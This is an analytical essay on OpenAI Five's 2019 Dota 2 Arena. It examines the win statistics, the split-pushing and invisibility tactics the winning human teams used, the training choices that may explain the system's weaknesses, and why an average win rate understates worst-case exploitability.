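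The streaks do fit with 22 winning teams, the number that both Player.One and The Verge give. The counts of 22 and 29 may differ because OpenAI sometimes counted a group that swapped a player as one team and sometimes as two. GamesBeat's figure of 115 winning players is consistent with this, since it is slightly too many for 22 fixed teams of five and too few for 29 teams with no players in common. But The Verge compares its 22 winners with the same total of 3,193 teams that Berner and colleagues use, so one of the two counts may simply be a mistake.

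The ten-game streak is less doubtful, since GamesBeat, Engadget, Player.One and ONE Esports all report it. But they probably all got it from OpenAI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The winning teams had usually tried several times. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games. If that figure covers all their games combined, they played about 175. If there were 29 such teams, they averaged six games each, nearly three times the average for all teams. Persistence may have helped them win, but a team that has just won also has more reason to keep playing.

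Humans won 27 games as the Radiant and 15 as the Dire, according to Player.One. Part of that difference comes from the Radiant side's advantage, since OpenAI's developers said it won about 55 percent of the games OpenAI Five played against itself. The rest could easily be luck. The human wins took between 26 minutes and an hour and 11 minutes, so beating the system didn't always require a long game.

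Most of the winners were very good players. The 115 winners averaged 6,500 in solo matchmaking rating, Dota's measure of individual skill. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. According to GamesBeat, 63 percent of the winners held the rank of Immortal, the highest in the game.

After the Arena, Brockman concluded that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that people find in hand-written game bots. The ratings support this, at least for the 78 hours people had to look for one. A few players may have been much weaker than the average, but there is no report of a low-ranked team winning repeatedly. The answer to Brockman's other question, whether strong teams could learn to win consistently, depends mostly on the one team that won ten games.

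### Common mistakes about the 99.4 percent

OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of its competitive games, but many reports described that figure as a share of people. GamesBeat did so in its headline, and Engadget wrote that the system had defeated "99.4 percent of all challengers". Berner and colleagues also write at one point that OpenAI Five defeated "99.4% of human players", though they describe the result correctly elsewhere.

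The share of players who never beat OpenAI Five happens to be close to its 99.4 percent win rate. WIN.gg counts 15,019 people in competitive mode, and if 115 of them won, 99.2 percent never did. That makes the title of Clayton's article, *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*, literally true. But the two figures could have been very different. If the team with ten wins had played another 500 games and won them all, OpenAI Five's win rate would have fallen to 93 percent, while the share of players who never beat it would have stayed the same.

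Another mistake is to apply the 99.4 percent win rate to all 42,729 Arena games. GamesBeat makes this easy to do by giving that total and then reporting 4,075 wins and a 99.4 percent win rate. About 83 percent of the games were cooperative, with copies of the network playing on the humans' side, so they do not measure whether a human team could beat OpenAI Five. The 4,075 wins also exclude abandoned games, which OpenAI had to count to reach 99.4 percent.

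Some reports confused games with wins or teams. *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* has OpenAI Five winning 99.4 percent of 7,215 games, but 7,215 is the number it won. WIN.gg describes the 42 losses as defeats by 42 different teams. Smaller errors include an outdated count of 18 heroes in GamesBeat and Clayton, and ONE Esports' figure of 34,466 cooperative games, probably a typo for 35,466.

The number of participants is less certain. OpenAI's announcement gave 30,937 players, but Berner and colleagues thank 39,356. The lower number fits better with WIN.gg's figures of 15,019 competitive and 18,689 cooperative players, which represent at most 33,708 people, and fewer if some played both modes. The higher number may include people who registered but never played, but OpenAI did not explain the difference.

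OpenAI also announced a total playing time of 10.7 years, which is probably the sum of each player's time. At GamesBeat's average of two and a half hours per player, 39,356 players would have spent about 11 years. The figure can't be the combined length of the 42,729 games, because the average game would then have lasted more than two hours.

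## How the winning teams played

Most of the teams that beat OpenAI Five seem to have done it by refusing to fight on equal terms. Greg Brockman described their approach to the technology site Motherboard while the Arena was still running, and Sputnik's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players* (2019) reports his comments. He said these teams exploited every weakness they could find, gradually built up resources and, most importantly, never gave the system "a fair fight". OpenAI Five had lost only nine games by then, and nobody had beaten it twice in a row, so Brockman was describing isolated wins that came before the ten-game streak.

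There isn't much evidence about how any of these teams won. In a Reddit question-and-answer session during the Arena, Jonathan Raiman of OpenAI said his team planned to publish the replays and an analysis of the results, including the heroes. But the technical account by Berner and colleagues gives only the totals for the Arena and doesn't describe how anyone won.

The remaining evidence is one press report on the ten-win team, the developers' answers on Reddit, and the impressions of people who played or watched. Nobody had similar teams try different strategies against the system to compare them. Most failed attempts also went unreported, as Irpan had predicted. A professional team that could beat OpenAI Five consistently would get a lot of free publicity, while a team that tried and failed could keep quiet.

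### Why the winners avoided fights

OpenAI Five was most dangerous when all ten heroes met in one place. Przemysław "Psyho" Dębiak, one of its developers, wrote in nadipity's session that its coordination made a five-hero push "way more scary" than the same push by humans. He added that it had many other strategies, although players often described the five-hero push as its only one.

Ambushes were also less useful than usual. A Reddit user complained that OpenAI Five's heroes disabled an attacker almost as soon as one appeared. The developer nadipity replied that this was due less to the system's reaction time than to its lack of surprise. A human needs a moment to understand that an enemy has come out of the fog, but the system responded as if it expected the attack.

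Humans did better when both sides knew what was coming. According to nadipity, the human almost always won a race for a bounty rune, a pickup that gives gold and appears at fixed times.

Human teams also could not rely on OpenAI Five's wounded heroes to retreat. Berner and colleagues note that human players are often cautious when their heroes have little health, while OpenAI Five was very precise about when such a hero could risk attacking.

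It therefore made sense to take gold and buildings where OpenAI Five had no heroes. Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, OG's captain, had reached a similar view after losing to it. In The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019), he says that a team would have to split up the system's heroes and exploit their flaws.

### The team that won ten games

ONE Esports gives the fullest account of how the ten-win team played, but the passage is short and does not name the team, the heroes it played or the source of the information. Player.One published the leader's username, which is the only clue to the players' identity.

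The team's basic plan was to split-push and avoid group fights. ONE Esports writes that players "would take one of the three lanes", which could mean that the whole team pushed one lane or that different players pushed different lanes. One lane would have been enough, since a team can reach the ancient without destroying the six towers in the other two lanes.

While pushing, the players also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could approach the human base. According to ONE Esports, this was a defensive measure. Without creeps nearby, backdoor protection stayed on, so OpenAI Five's heroes did little lasting damage to the buildings they attacked. The team could therefore slow a five-hero push without fighting it. The outermost towers have no such protection, so the team presumably defended them in some other way or gave them up.

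Killing the creeps probably helped the attack as well, by clearing the way for the team's own creeps to reach OpenAI Five's buildings.

The greatest risk for a split-pusher is getting caught alone. The team reduced this risk by using invisibility to escape when several enemy heroes came after a player, and to attack buildings and then run away. Riki, one of the 17 available heroes, can turn invisible, but there is no report that the team chose him. Items can also make a hero invisible.

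OpenAI Five evidently sent heroes after these players, since they had attacks to escape. This fits Berner and colleagues' observation that it moved its heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human teams do. At least sometimes, it sent heroes to the right place and they failed to catch anyone, so the problem was probably not that all five stayed together and ignored everything else.

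The games ended quickly once the ancient was exposed. The players had bought items good for damaging buildings, and ONE Esports writes that OpenAI Five was not "reactive enough" to protect its ancient.

Human teams usually split-push to break up a stronger group before a later fight. If ONE Esports is right, the ten-win team could finish the game without winning a large fight.

Much is still unknown, including which buildings fell first, how many players stayed back to defend, how long the games lasted, and how many games the team lost before or after the streak. No human win in the Arena took less than 26 minutes, so the streak must have required more than four hours of play. The team therefore had plenty of time to practice against an opponent that never adapted.

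### Invisibility and smoke

In a tweet that ONE Esports quotes, Brockman gave invisibility as an example of something OpenAI Five had not mastered but could still learn. He called the scripted parts of the system a weakness that more training would not change.

Players reported a similar problem with Smoke of Deceit, an item that hides a group of heroes until they come close to an enemy hero or tower. One asked in nadipity's session whether practice in special scenarios could fix the system's trouble with smoke, wards and invisibility. Susan Zhang did not dispute the problem and answered that OpenAI had tried several ways of changing the training games to make such skills easier to learn. Zhang's only example was that OpenAI gave Roshan random health.

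More training might not have solved the whole problem. A team usually needs an item to see invisible enemies, often a consumable called a sentry ward. According to nadipity, a script controlled when OpenAI Five bought wards and healing items. So even if the network had learned that it was facing an invisible hero, it could not have bought extra sentry wards in response.

The ten-win team is the only one known to have won repeatedly using invisibility. It also split-pushed, so it's impossible to tell how much each tactic contributed. OG picked Riki, an invisible hero, against the system and lost, which suggests that having such a hero was not enough to win, though that was only one game. No team is reported to have won repeatedly with smoke.

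### Spells the system could not see

Some spells affect an area of ground. The hero Sniper's Shrapnel damages and slows enemies inside a circle for several seconds, and Earthshaker's Fissure raises a ridge of rock that blocks the way.

The user RogueCarpet wrote in nadipity's session that OpenAI Five could not see where Shrapnel or Fissure was. Its heroes would walk into Shrapnel, take damage and walk out again. They could detect a Fissure only when they tried to move somewhere and their route differed from the expected one.

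Zhang agreed, adding that in any engineering project there would be "observations that we forget to integrate". The developer nadipity gave another example. For a long time, the system did not attack the homing missile of a hero called Gyrocopter, and the team eventually realized that they had never given the system a way to see or target it.

RogueCarpet blamed the game's programming interface for leaving out the positions of the spells. Judging by the developers' answers, OpenAI was at least partly to blame, because it was far from using everything the interface provided. Either way, a human could see a large dangerous area that OpenAI Five could not. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the system lacked some "small pieces of information" available to humans.

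There is no report of a team winning even one game because of this weakness, though it looks easier to use than any other that players found. Sniper can cast Shrapnel in front of a tower from a safe distance, which takes no special skill. But OpenAI Five's heroes left the circle once it began to hurt them, so each cast may have gained the human team only a little damage and a few seconds.

Earthshaker's Fissure may have been more valuable. OpenAI Five had trouble with the spell and so undervalued Earthshaker in the draft, which left him available to human teams who could use him better. Again, nobody reported a series of wins with him.

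Raiman also said that OpenAI limited how many units the system could observe at once, so on a crowded map it received data only on the units closest to its heroes. In principle, this could have helped a split-pusher by hiding creeps that were attacking a distant building. But the system always received the health of its buildings, and no player claimed to have exploited the limit.

### Poor warding

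Wards are items that a team places on the map to watch an area for several minutes. Players noticed OpenAI Five putting four of them in the same spot, which wastes three.

The developers confirmed that OpenAI Five used wards badly, but were not sure why. Zhang theorized that heroes dropped wards to make room for more valuable items. Similarly, nadipity said that the script kept buying wards, and that when the courier delivered something a hero didn't want, the hero often used it right away.

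Dębiak called the warding "one of those weird mysteries" and was fairly sure it had been much better at the Benchmark in August 2018. If he was right, the system got worse at warding while its overall play improved greatly. He also put warding first in a list of things that were unexpectedly hard for the system to learn.

OpenAI Five's poor warding would have helped any team that wanted to avoid fights, especially a split-pusher, who has to move through the fog unseen. It may also be part of what Sundstein meant by exploitable flaws in how the system handled vision. But bad wards alone don't lose a game, and nobody attributed a particular win to them.

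### Last-hitting and gold

A hero earns gold from an enemy creep by landing the killing blow, which players call a last hit. OpenAI described the June 2018 version as weak at last-hitting, but there is little reason to assume that the weakness lasted until the Arena ten months later. No developer confirmed it in the later version, and no team reported winning because of it.

OpenAI's training methods could produce good last-hitting. OpenAI estimated that its 2017 one-on-one bot would get about 97 last hits in ten minutes in an empty lane, where the theoretical maximum was 101. A program OpenAI had written by hand got 70. This is only indirect evidence about OpenAI Five, because last-hitting is harder in a five-on-five game, where opponents interfere and teammates have to share the creeps.

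Players did see the later version waste gold in another way. Creeps that belong to neither team live in forest camps, and a camp refills only when it is empty. OpenAI Five's heroes sometimes killed all but one of the creeps and left, so the camp did not refill. According to nadipity, it was unclear whether the system had learned this rule, and even less clear whether it had learned the timing.

A team that avoided fights and gathered gold efficiently could have benefited from such mistakes. That would fit Brockman's remark about gradually building up resources, but there are no figures for how much gold OpenAI Five lost this way.

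### Failure to set traps

When a hero keeps returning to the same lane, a good human team hides there and waits. A Reddit user called Wivyx, who had watched some of the human wins, thought OpenAI Five never did this. It seemed to react only to what was visible, and not to predict that a hero who often pushed the top lane would soon be back.

Zhang did not directly confirm or deny this. The answer in nadipity's session was that OpenAI Five's way of working is hard to compare with human reasoning, and that it had learned to counter the strategies it developed during training. As an example of how its judgment could differ from a human's, Zhang cited its confidence midway through the first game against OG, when most people thought the game was even.

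When asked about long-term planning, Raiman said preliminary analysis suggested that OpenAI Five committed to particular towers and objectives 60 to 90 seconds in advance. That is two or three waves of creeps, which should be enough time to prepare an ambush. But Raiman did not discuss whether OpenAI Five could predict where an enemy hero would go, which is different from planning to attack a tower.

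The ten-game streak fits Wivyx's impression, since a team that used the same method every time should have been easy to anticipate. But the streak doesn't prove it, because a spectator might have missed a trap if OpenAI Five's heroes had waited in the right place and the human had escaped by turning invisible.

### Scripts and fixed habits

Brockman also told Motherboard that some of the weaknesses people exploited came from the scripted parts of the system. The item script is the most likely example. Dębiak explained in nadipity's session that OpenAI varied the items in training, so the network had practice against different purchases. But OpenAI Five's own purchases were still mostly fixed, so it could not buy different items to counter the ones the ten-win team used to destroy buildings.

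OpenAI had tried letting the network choose its items, and Dębiak called the results promising, but the team ran out of time before the OG match and the Arena.

The network also had some predictable habits. OpenAI's test teams noticed that when it played as the Dire, it put too much effort into taking the outermost Radiant tower in the bottom lane. A Radiant team that knew this could have prepared for the attack or pushed somewhere else, but no winning team is known to have exploited the habit. Humans did win more often as the Radiant, though that side has a general advantage.

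Dębiak also thought OpenAI Five attacked barracks in the wrong order. Each lane has one barracks for melee creeps, which fight up close, and one for ranged creeps. Humans normally destroy the melee barracks first because it matters more. Dębiak allowed a small chance that the system's order was right. Even if it was a mistake, it would only have given a losing human team a little more time.

### How much skill the strategies needed

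Some of what the ten-win team did was easy, such as buying an item that damages buildings and attacking an undefended ancient. The hard part was staying alive until then. A player had to kill creeps deep in enemy territory, guess from very little information when OpenAI Five's heroes were coming, and leave in time. Meanwhile, the teammates had to delay a five-hero push without letting it turn into a fight. A wrong guess could lead to the kind of fight the system was best at.

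OpenAI's one-on-one bot had also lost to both easy and difficult strategies. OpenAI credited the hardest one, the quick series of early spells, to players rated 6,000 to 7,000. The average winner in the Arena was rated 6,500, so their strategies were probably closer to the difficult kind.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI did not publish the losing teams' ratings, and when a Reddit user asked for win rates by rating, Dębiak replied that the developers had only the public data. Strong players may have been more likely to enter or to keep trying. The average also covers all 115 winners, and nobody reported separate ratings for the five or so players who won ten games. Engadget was guessing when it called that team "presumably fantastic".

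Skill alone was clearly not enough. OG and Alliance had some of the best players in the world, and neither won a game against OpenAI Five in 2019. Alpha Red, a professional team, was the first human team to win in the Arena, but there is no report that it won repeatedly. The team that won ten games probably succeeded because it had a suitable plan and enough time to practice it.

Knowing the plan may not have been enough either. While the Arena was still open, a user in nadipity's session mentioned split-pushing and Shrapnel as weaknesses that other people had already noticed. The basic idea was therefore public, yet very few teams won. This isn't strong evidence that the strategy needed expert players, because nobody counted how many teams tried it, and there are no reports of teams that copied the ten-win team and lost.

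Other teams may have had little time to study the winning games and practice the same approach, because the streak came after the first 1,900 games and may have ended only shortly before the Arena closed.

The other winning teams don't seem to have found a strategy as dependable. Teams with at least one victory won 24 percent of their games, or about 19 percent without the ten-game streak.

A commenter on Hacker News claimed, without giving a source, that the best players in the Arena won more than half of their games once they had learned how to play against the five-hero push. The 24 percent figure doesn't rule this out, because it includes games that teams lost while they were still learning. But apart from the ten-win team, only the few teams with three straight wins show any sign of such improvement.

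Another commenter there called the system "trivial to beat" with a technique it had never encountered. That is hard to believe, because people looked for such a technique in thousands of games.

The ten-win team's method was probably an exploit, even if it was hard to carry out, because it worked ten times in a row against a system that had beaten the world champions. The best way to tell whether the wins came from the method or from the players' skill would have been for a second team to try it. WIN.gg wrote that two teams with winning streaks seemed to have figured out the best strategy, but did not describe how either of them played.

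## What the training records say about the weakness

OpenAI Five trained for ten months, yet one team beat it ten times in a row, reportedly by split-pushing. The system might have kept this weakness because its training opponents all played alike, its rewards favored fighting, or it lacked some information or tool it needed.

OpenAI measured a few of these effects in experiments. For others, the only evidence is a developer's statement. Any link between a feature of the training and the games lost to split-pushing is conjecture.

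### Training against itself

The network played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and 20 percent against past versions. Berner and colleagues included the past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a network forgets how to play against a wide range of opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat its latest version.

This can happen because a player can learn to beat its latest opponent without getting better overall. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if every player has a single rating, f, and the result between players v and w depends only on f(v) − f(w). In a transitive game, a player who beats the latest version will also beat all the weaker ones before it. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*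 (2024), a game is non-transitive when one strategy beats a second and the second beats a third, but the first doesn't beat the third.

In a game like that, self-play can go in circles, improving against one opponent while getting worse against another. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. They write that cycles often arise when players move at the same time or can't see everything, and both are true of Dota 2. In their experiments, methods that trained against a population of opponents did much better than self-play. But those were simple games about dividing resources, and nobody has published a measurement of how large Dota 2's cyclic part is.

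Suppose an early version of OpenAI Five sometimes split-pushed, and a later version learned to catch the hero who was pushing alone. Split-pushing would then stop working, and the network would stop doing it. The network would get hardly any more practice defending against split-pushing, and it could lose the skill in later training without losing many games as a result. It would still do well against nearly every opponent it met in training, but a human team that split-pushed would be unfamiliar to it.

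The games against past versions should have reduced this risk, but how much depends on which versions OpenAI's program chose. Each past version had a quality score, q, and the program chose it with a probability proportional to e^q. It therefore chose a version about 1/150 as often as one that scored five points higher. Every ten training iterations, the program added the current network to the pool with a score equal to the highest there.

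When the current network beat a past version, the program lowered that version's score:

new q = q − 0.01 / (N × p)

Here N is the number of past versions and p is the chance of choosing a given version. When the past version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by p compensates for some versions rarely being chosen. On average, each version's score fell in proportion to how often the current network could beat it, so the score of a version that lost 90 percent of its games fell three times as fast as the score of one that lost 30 percent.

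This is a sensible way to find difficult opponents, but it could be slow to reveal that the network has forgotten a skill. If an old version split-pushed well but the network had long since learned to beat it, that version would have a low score and seldom play. If the network then forgot how to defend, the old version's score would not rise, even if it won every game. It would play more often only as the other versions' scores fell.

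Berner and colleagues found that the program chose from many more past versions once progress slowed, which should have helped. But every past version came from the same training run, so if none of them had ever split-pushed well, no way of choosing among them could have provided the practice. OpenAI has not published how the past versions played, so it's impossible to tell whether the network forgot how to handle split-pushing or never learned.

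A player in nadipity's question-and-answer session suggested another explanation, that neural networks learn through small changes and the step from a five-hero push to split-pushing might have been too big. Susan Zhang of OpenAI replied that the team had no way to measure how far apart two strategies were for the network, and that the step was not necessarily a large one.

### Five heroes in one lane

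At one stage of training, OpenAI noticed that the heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who came. Berner and colleagues describe this as a large local minimum, a strategy that is hard to leave because small changes make the results worse, even though a very different one would work better. Staying together earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team missed the gold and experience in the other two lanes.

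OpenAI responded with "lane assignments". In each training game, it randomly assigned every hero to one or more lanes and took away 0.15 points for each second the hero spent elsewhere. Seven seconds in the wrong lane lost a hero slightly more points than dying. *Dota Reward Function*, an earlier note by the developer David Farhi (dfarhi, 2018), gives the penalty as 0.02. The two figures agree if the smaller one applied to each of the network's 7.5 actions a second.

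During training, OpenAI penalized heroes for leaving their assigned lanes only early in the game, and it ended the penalty at a random time. In games against people, OpenAI set the network's input to allow every hero to go anywhere. Lane assignments therefore gave the heroes practice at spreading out early, but did not directly teach the team how to respond to a lone attacker half an hour later.

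They may not have been necessary even for their original purpose. Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without them and found little benefit. This is one of the few possible causes that OpenAI tested directly, but the test measured general skill. OpenAI rated its networks against a fixed set of 83 reference agents, mostly earlier versions of OpenAI Five. If none of those agents split-pushed, a network could have become much better or worse at defending against split-pushing without any change in its rating.

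After the losses of August 2018, OpenAI traced the system's aggressive style to the five invulnerable couriers used in the Benchmark. It removed the extra couriers that month but kept training the same network, so some of that style may have survived until April 2019. OpenAI later trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch under the final rules, but did not report whether Rerun grouped its heroes less than the original did.

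In nadipity's session, the developer Przemysław Dębiak said that because OpenAI Five played only against itself, it "greatly" undervalued how strong its five-hero push would be against humans. This is close to the opposite of what the evidence above suggests, which is that training made OpenAI Five rely too heavily on the push and leave the rest of the map open to split-pushers.

He reasons that a push in self-play often fails because the five defenders coordinate as well as the attackers do. Human defenders coordinate less well, so the same push would work more often against them. The network had no way to learn this from its training games, so it may have passed up pushes that would have won.

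If Dębiak was right, OpenAI Five may have grouped its heroes too little in the Arena, and split-pushing may have worked partly because the system gave its opponents too much time. The system could also have been unprepared for a lone attacker, since training only against itself could cause both problems. Dębiak gave no figures, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison of how often the system's pushes succeeded against humans and against copies of itself.

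He also said that early movement between lanes was easier for the network to learn than the team had expected, although it reduces reward at first. This is a reason to doubt that the network was simply stuck in its old strategy of keeping five heroes in one lane.

### Points for towers, gold and winning

OpenAI did not reward the network only for winning, because a single result at the end of a long game gives little information about which of thousands of actions helped. It also gave points for things that good players generally try to do. Berner and colleagues think these points probably influenced the system's style of play. The main ones were:

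| Event | Points | Who received them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a second-tier tower | 3 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Getting Roshan's reviving item | 5 | Every hero on the team |
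| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gained it |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 | The hero who gained it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |

OpenAI set a penalty of 0.6 for killing a hero because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which would otherwise have made the total reward too large.

OpenAI also subtracted each team's average points from the other team's. A team that lost a tower therefore lost as many points as its opponents gained. dfarhi notes that this automatically rewarded a team for saving a tower that would otherwise have fallen. Two thirds of the points for a building came gradually as its health fell, so the network began to lose points as soon as a lone hero started hitting one of its towers.

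By the end of training, the five heroes shared all their individual points equally. A third-tier tower was then worth 22.5 points to the whole team, the same as 3,750 gold. A death lost the team only one point, plus the value of any gold and experience the enemy gained from it. It's therefore unlikely that OpenAI Five lost buildings because its rewards favored fights over buildings.

The points also changed with time. Late in a game, heroes are much stronger and earn more of everything, so without a correction the network would have learned mostly from the later stages. OpenAI wanted the early game to count as well, because a team that plays it badly may never recover. It therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

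0.6^(T/10 min)

where T is the time since the game began. At 20 minutes the multiplier is 0.36, so a third-tier tower is worth 1.62 points. At 45 minutes the multiplier is about 0.10, and the same tower is worth only 0.45. Winning is still worth 5.

This could have led the network to neglect towers late in the game, when split-pushing is often most dangerous. But losing a tower also makes a team less likely to win. Since the winners gain 5 points and the losers lose 5, each hero's reward is 10 points higher for a win than for a loss. If losing a tower at 45 minutes lowers a team's chance of winning by ten percentage points and the game is near its end, each hero's expected reward falls by about 1 point, more than twice the direct loss of 0.45.

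But the network had to learn this connection from games against itself. If it misjudged how dangerous a lone attacker was late in the game, the 0.45 points for the tower did little to correct the mistake. This is conjecture, since OpenAI did not publish a test of other time scalings.

OpenAI did run a small experiment that gave points only for the result. The network learned much more slowly but eventually beat a program that the company had written by hand. Berner and colleagues watched some of the games and thought it played the early stages less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. So a network can learn to fight as a group without any points for kills, gold or towers. This agent was far weaker than OpenAI Five and might have played differently after more training.

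### An improvement that training missed

Another finding suggests that the chance of winning could change even when the points stayed about the same. While investigating a failed update, a member of the OpenAI team replaced 128 of the network's parameters with zeros. The altered network won about 55 percent of its games against the original, although it earned roughly the same number of points.

These parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment in which OpenAI varied how much the heroes shared their rewards. They no longer carried any information about the game. Changing them in random directions always made the network worse, and OpenAI did not know why zero was special.

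The 55 percent was measured, but Berner and colleagues did not test their plausible explanation that training had missed the improvement because it barely changed the points. A better defense against split-pushing could have gone undiscovered for the same reason. The points for buildings make that less likely, because a team that defended its towers better would normally earn more of those points.

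### How far ahead the network looked

Split-pushing can take several minutes to pay off, so a network that cared only about the next minute would handle it badly. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor, γ, controls how much future rewards count. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ, which is slightly less than one. Berner and colleagues convert this into a planning horizon:

H = T/(1 − γ)

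In this formula, T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37 percent of its value. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives γ as 1 − 1/6300, which makes the horizon 840 seconds, or 14 minutes.

OpenAI had started with a horizon of 60 seconds and lengthened it during training. A tower that will fall in five minutes counts for 19 percent of its value with a horizon of 180 seconds, and 70 percent with a horizon of 840 seconds.

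To test the effect of the horizon, OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the original, up to the longest horizons tested, between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. OpenAI later concluded that going from 360 to 840 seconds had not mattered much, because Rerun reached the same skill without it.

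By April 2019, a short horizon was probably not the problem. But giving weight to outcomes ten minutes away during training doesn't guarantee that the model will predict them well, especially when those outcomes depend on an opponent's plans.

Raiman and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict from the main network's memory which buildings each team would soon destroy, and tested them on 1,000 self-play games. Predictions about a team's own targets stopped improving after about 10,000 versions of the main network, while predictions about enemy attacks kept improving until training ended at 56,000 versions.

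The network's memory contained information about coming attacks on its buildings. The network seems to have learned to predict these attacks more slowly than it learned to predict its own, and might have improved with more training. But the attackers in this test were copies of the same network. Its predictions could have been much worse against a human who split-pushed, which Raiman and colleagues did not test.

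One moment in the first game against OG may show a related problem. All five of OpenAI Five's heroes were attacking a tower in the middle lane when a few OG heroes arrived to defend it. Most of the attackers chased the defenders a fair distance away, and the network's estimates of how likely those attackers were to help destroy the tower fell. Split-pushers try to draw heroes away in this way. This was a single incident, though, and OpenAI Five won the game.

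### Missing information

The network could observe at most 30 creeps from each team, so on a crowded map, a wave attacking a distant tower could drop out of view.

The limit of thirty creeps probably mattered little, because thirty creeps is several waves and the network also received a rough map of 100 tiles showing how many creeps each team had in each tile. OpenAI published no measurements of how often the limit applied or whether raising it helped.

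Players thought OpenAI Five could not see Sniper's Shrapnel on the ground, and its developers seemed to agree. But Berner and colleagues list nearby area spells among the network's observations, and they record an improvement to that information in January 2019. Perhaps the information was incomplete, or the network had not learned to use it well.

### Items the network rarely or never faced

The script that bought OpenAI Five's items could not respond to a split-pusher, and it may also have limited what the network learned about its opponents. In training, OpenAI randomly removed, added or swapped items in each hero's usual purchases. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that teams with these randomized items probably played worse than teams with the carefully chosen standard ones.

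The ten-win team deliberately combined items for escaping with items for destroying buildings quickly. The random changes may sometimes have produced similar combinations, but the network controlling those heroes would also have had to use them effectively. So OpenAI Five probably had little practice against a whole team equipped this way.

The ban on illusions and most summoned creatures made split-pushing harder for human teams, but it also affected self-play. A network that could send an illusion down a lane might have discovered split-pushing more easily, because it would have risked an illusion instead of a hero. OpenAI did not train a version without the ban, so there is no way to check.

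OpenAI had also banned invisibility in its internal matches of June 2018. By August, its list of restrictions no longer included the ban, which would have given the system at least eight months to practice before the Arena. The early ban is therefore a poor explanation for the system's trouble with invisible heroes there.

### Preparing for unfamiliar play

OpenAI knew that people would play in ways that had not come up in training, and it responded mainly by making the training games more varied. It chose the heroes on both teams at random, slightly altered their starting level, gold, armor, speed and other qualities, and varied items and lane assignments. Berner and colleagues reasoned that a network would need experience of many different situations to handle human strategies.

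When a tester kept beating the earlier one-on-one bot, OpenAI increased the random variation in the bot's training, and the tester began to lose. This is the closest OpenAI came to showing that a change in training could remove a weakness that a person had learned to exploit, but it involved one tester in a much simpler game.

Random variation also changes the conditions of a game more than it changes the players' strategies. Extra speed makes split-pushing safer because the hero can escape more easily, but the network still has to try split-pushing. Berner and colleagues recognized that, in general, a network is unlikely to find a skill by chance if it needs a long, specific series of actions and any departure from them loses reward.

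Split-pushing fits that description well, since one mistake can get the lone hero killed. OpenAI had solved a similar problem with Roshan by sometimes making him weak enough to kill easily. Its list of random changes contains nothing comparable to make a first successful split-push easy.

OpenAI Five most likely lost to split-pushing because it rarely or never faced a good split-pushing team in training. That would explain the weakness even if the rewards were reasonable and the network had all the information it needed. But no published experiment isolated the cause of these losses. To isolate it, OpenAI would have had to change one part of the training at a time and test each resulting agent against the same split-pushing team. OpenAI stopped training OpenAI Five on April 22, 2019, the day after the Arena closed.

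## What a 99.4 percent win rate can and cannot show

The ten-game streak lowered OpenAI Five's win rate in competitive Arena games only from 99.6 percent to 99.4 percent. An average over thousands of games barely changes if one strong opponent plays only a few of them.

### The average opponent and the worst one

Let p(s) be the chance that an opponent s beats the frozen model in a single game, and let w(s) be the share of Arena games that s played. The Arena measured the average loss rate over everyone who came:

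average loss rate = sum of w(s) × p(s)

Exploitability depends on the worst case among all possible opponents, including those who never came:

worst-case loss rate = largest p(s)

The same average win rate is consistent with very different worst cases. If OpenAI Five had a 0.58 percent chance of losing to any team, its expected win rate would be 99.4 percent. It would also be 99.4 percent if the system lost 58 percent of its games against an opponent it met in 1 percent of them and won all the others, because 0.58 × 0.01 = 0.0058. Even an opponent that always beat OpenAI Five would be consistent with this average if it played only 42 of the 7,257 games and the system won the rest.

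In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured how 43 programs did on average and against their toughest opponents in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 rounds. A program called Phasenbott beat its opponents by 232 points on average, but lost by 112 to the one that did best against it. Another, Shofar, won by only 152 points on average, but its average loss to its toughest opponent was only 17 points.

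The most damaging opponent in a group may not be the most damaging one possible. Lanctot and colleagues also trained learning programs to beat each of the 43. On average, the most damaging opponent in the original group won only about 75 percent as many points as the best of these programs. Similarly, the win rate of the most successful human team in the Arena is only a minimum for OpenAI Five's worst-case loss rate.

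*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of programs that play the strategy game StarCraft II, bases its measure of robustness on an agent's worst result against a fixed list of opponents. This measure wouldn't work well on the Arena's results, because a team that won its only game would have a perfect record. Estimating p(s) takes many games against the same team.

Good average results can hide serious weaknesses. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) found that the programs it examined, including the second and third best in that year's main computer poker competition, would all lose substantially more against a worst-case opponent than a player who folded every hand. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that card-game agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to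 beat it, though only one such opponent was trained for each agent.

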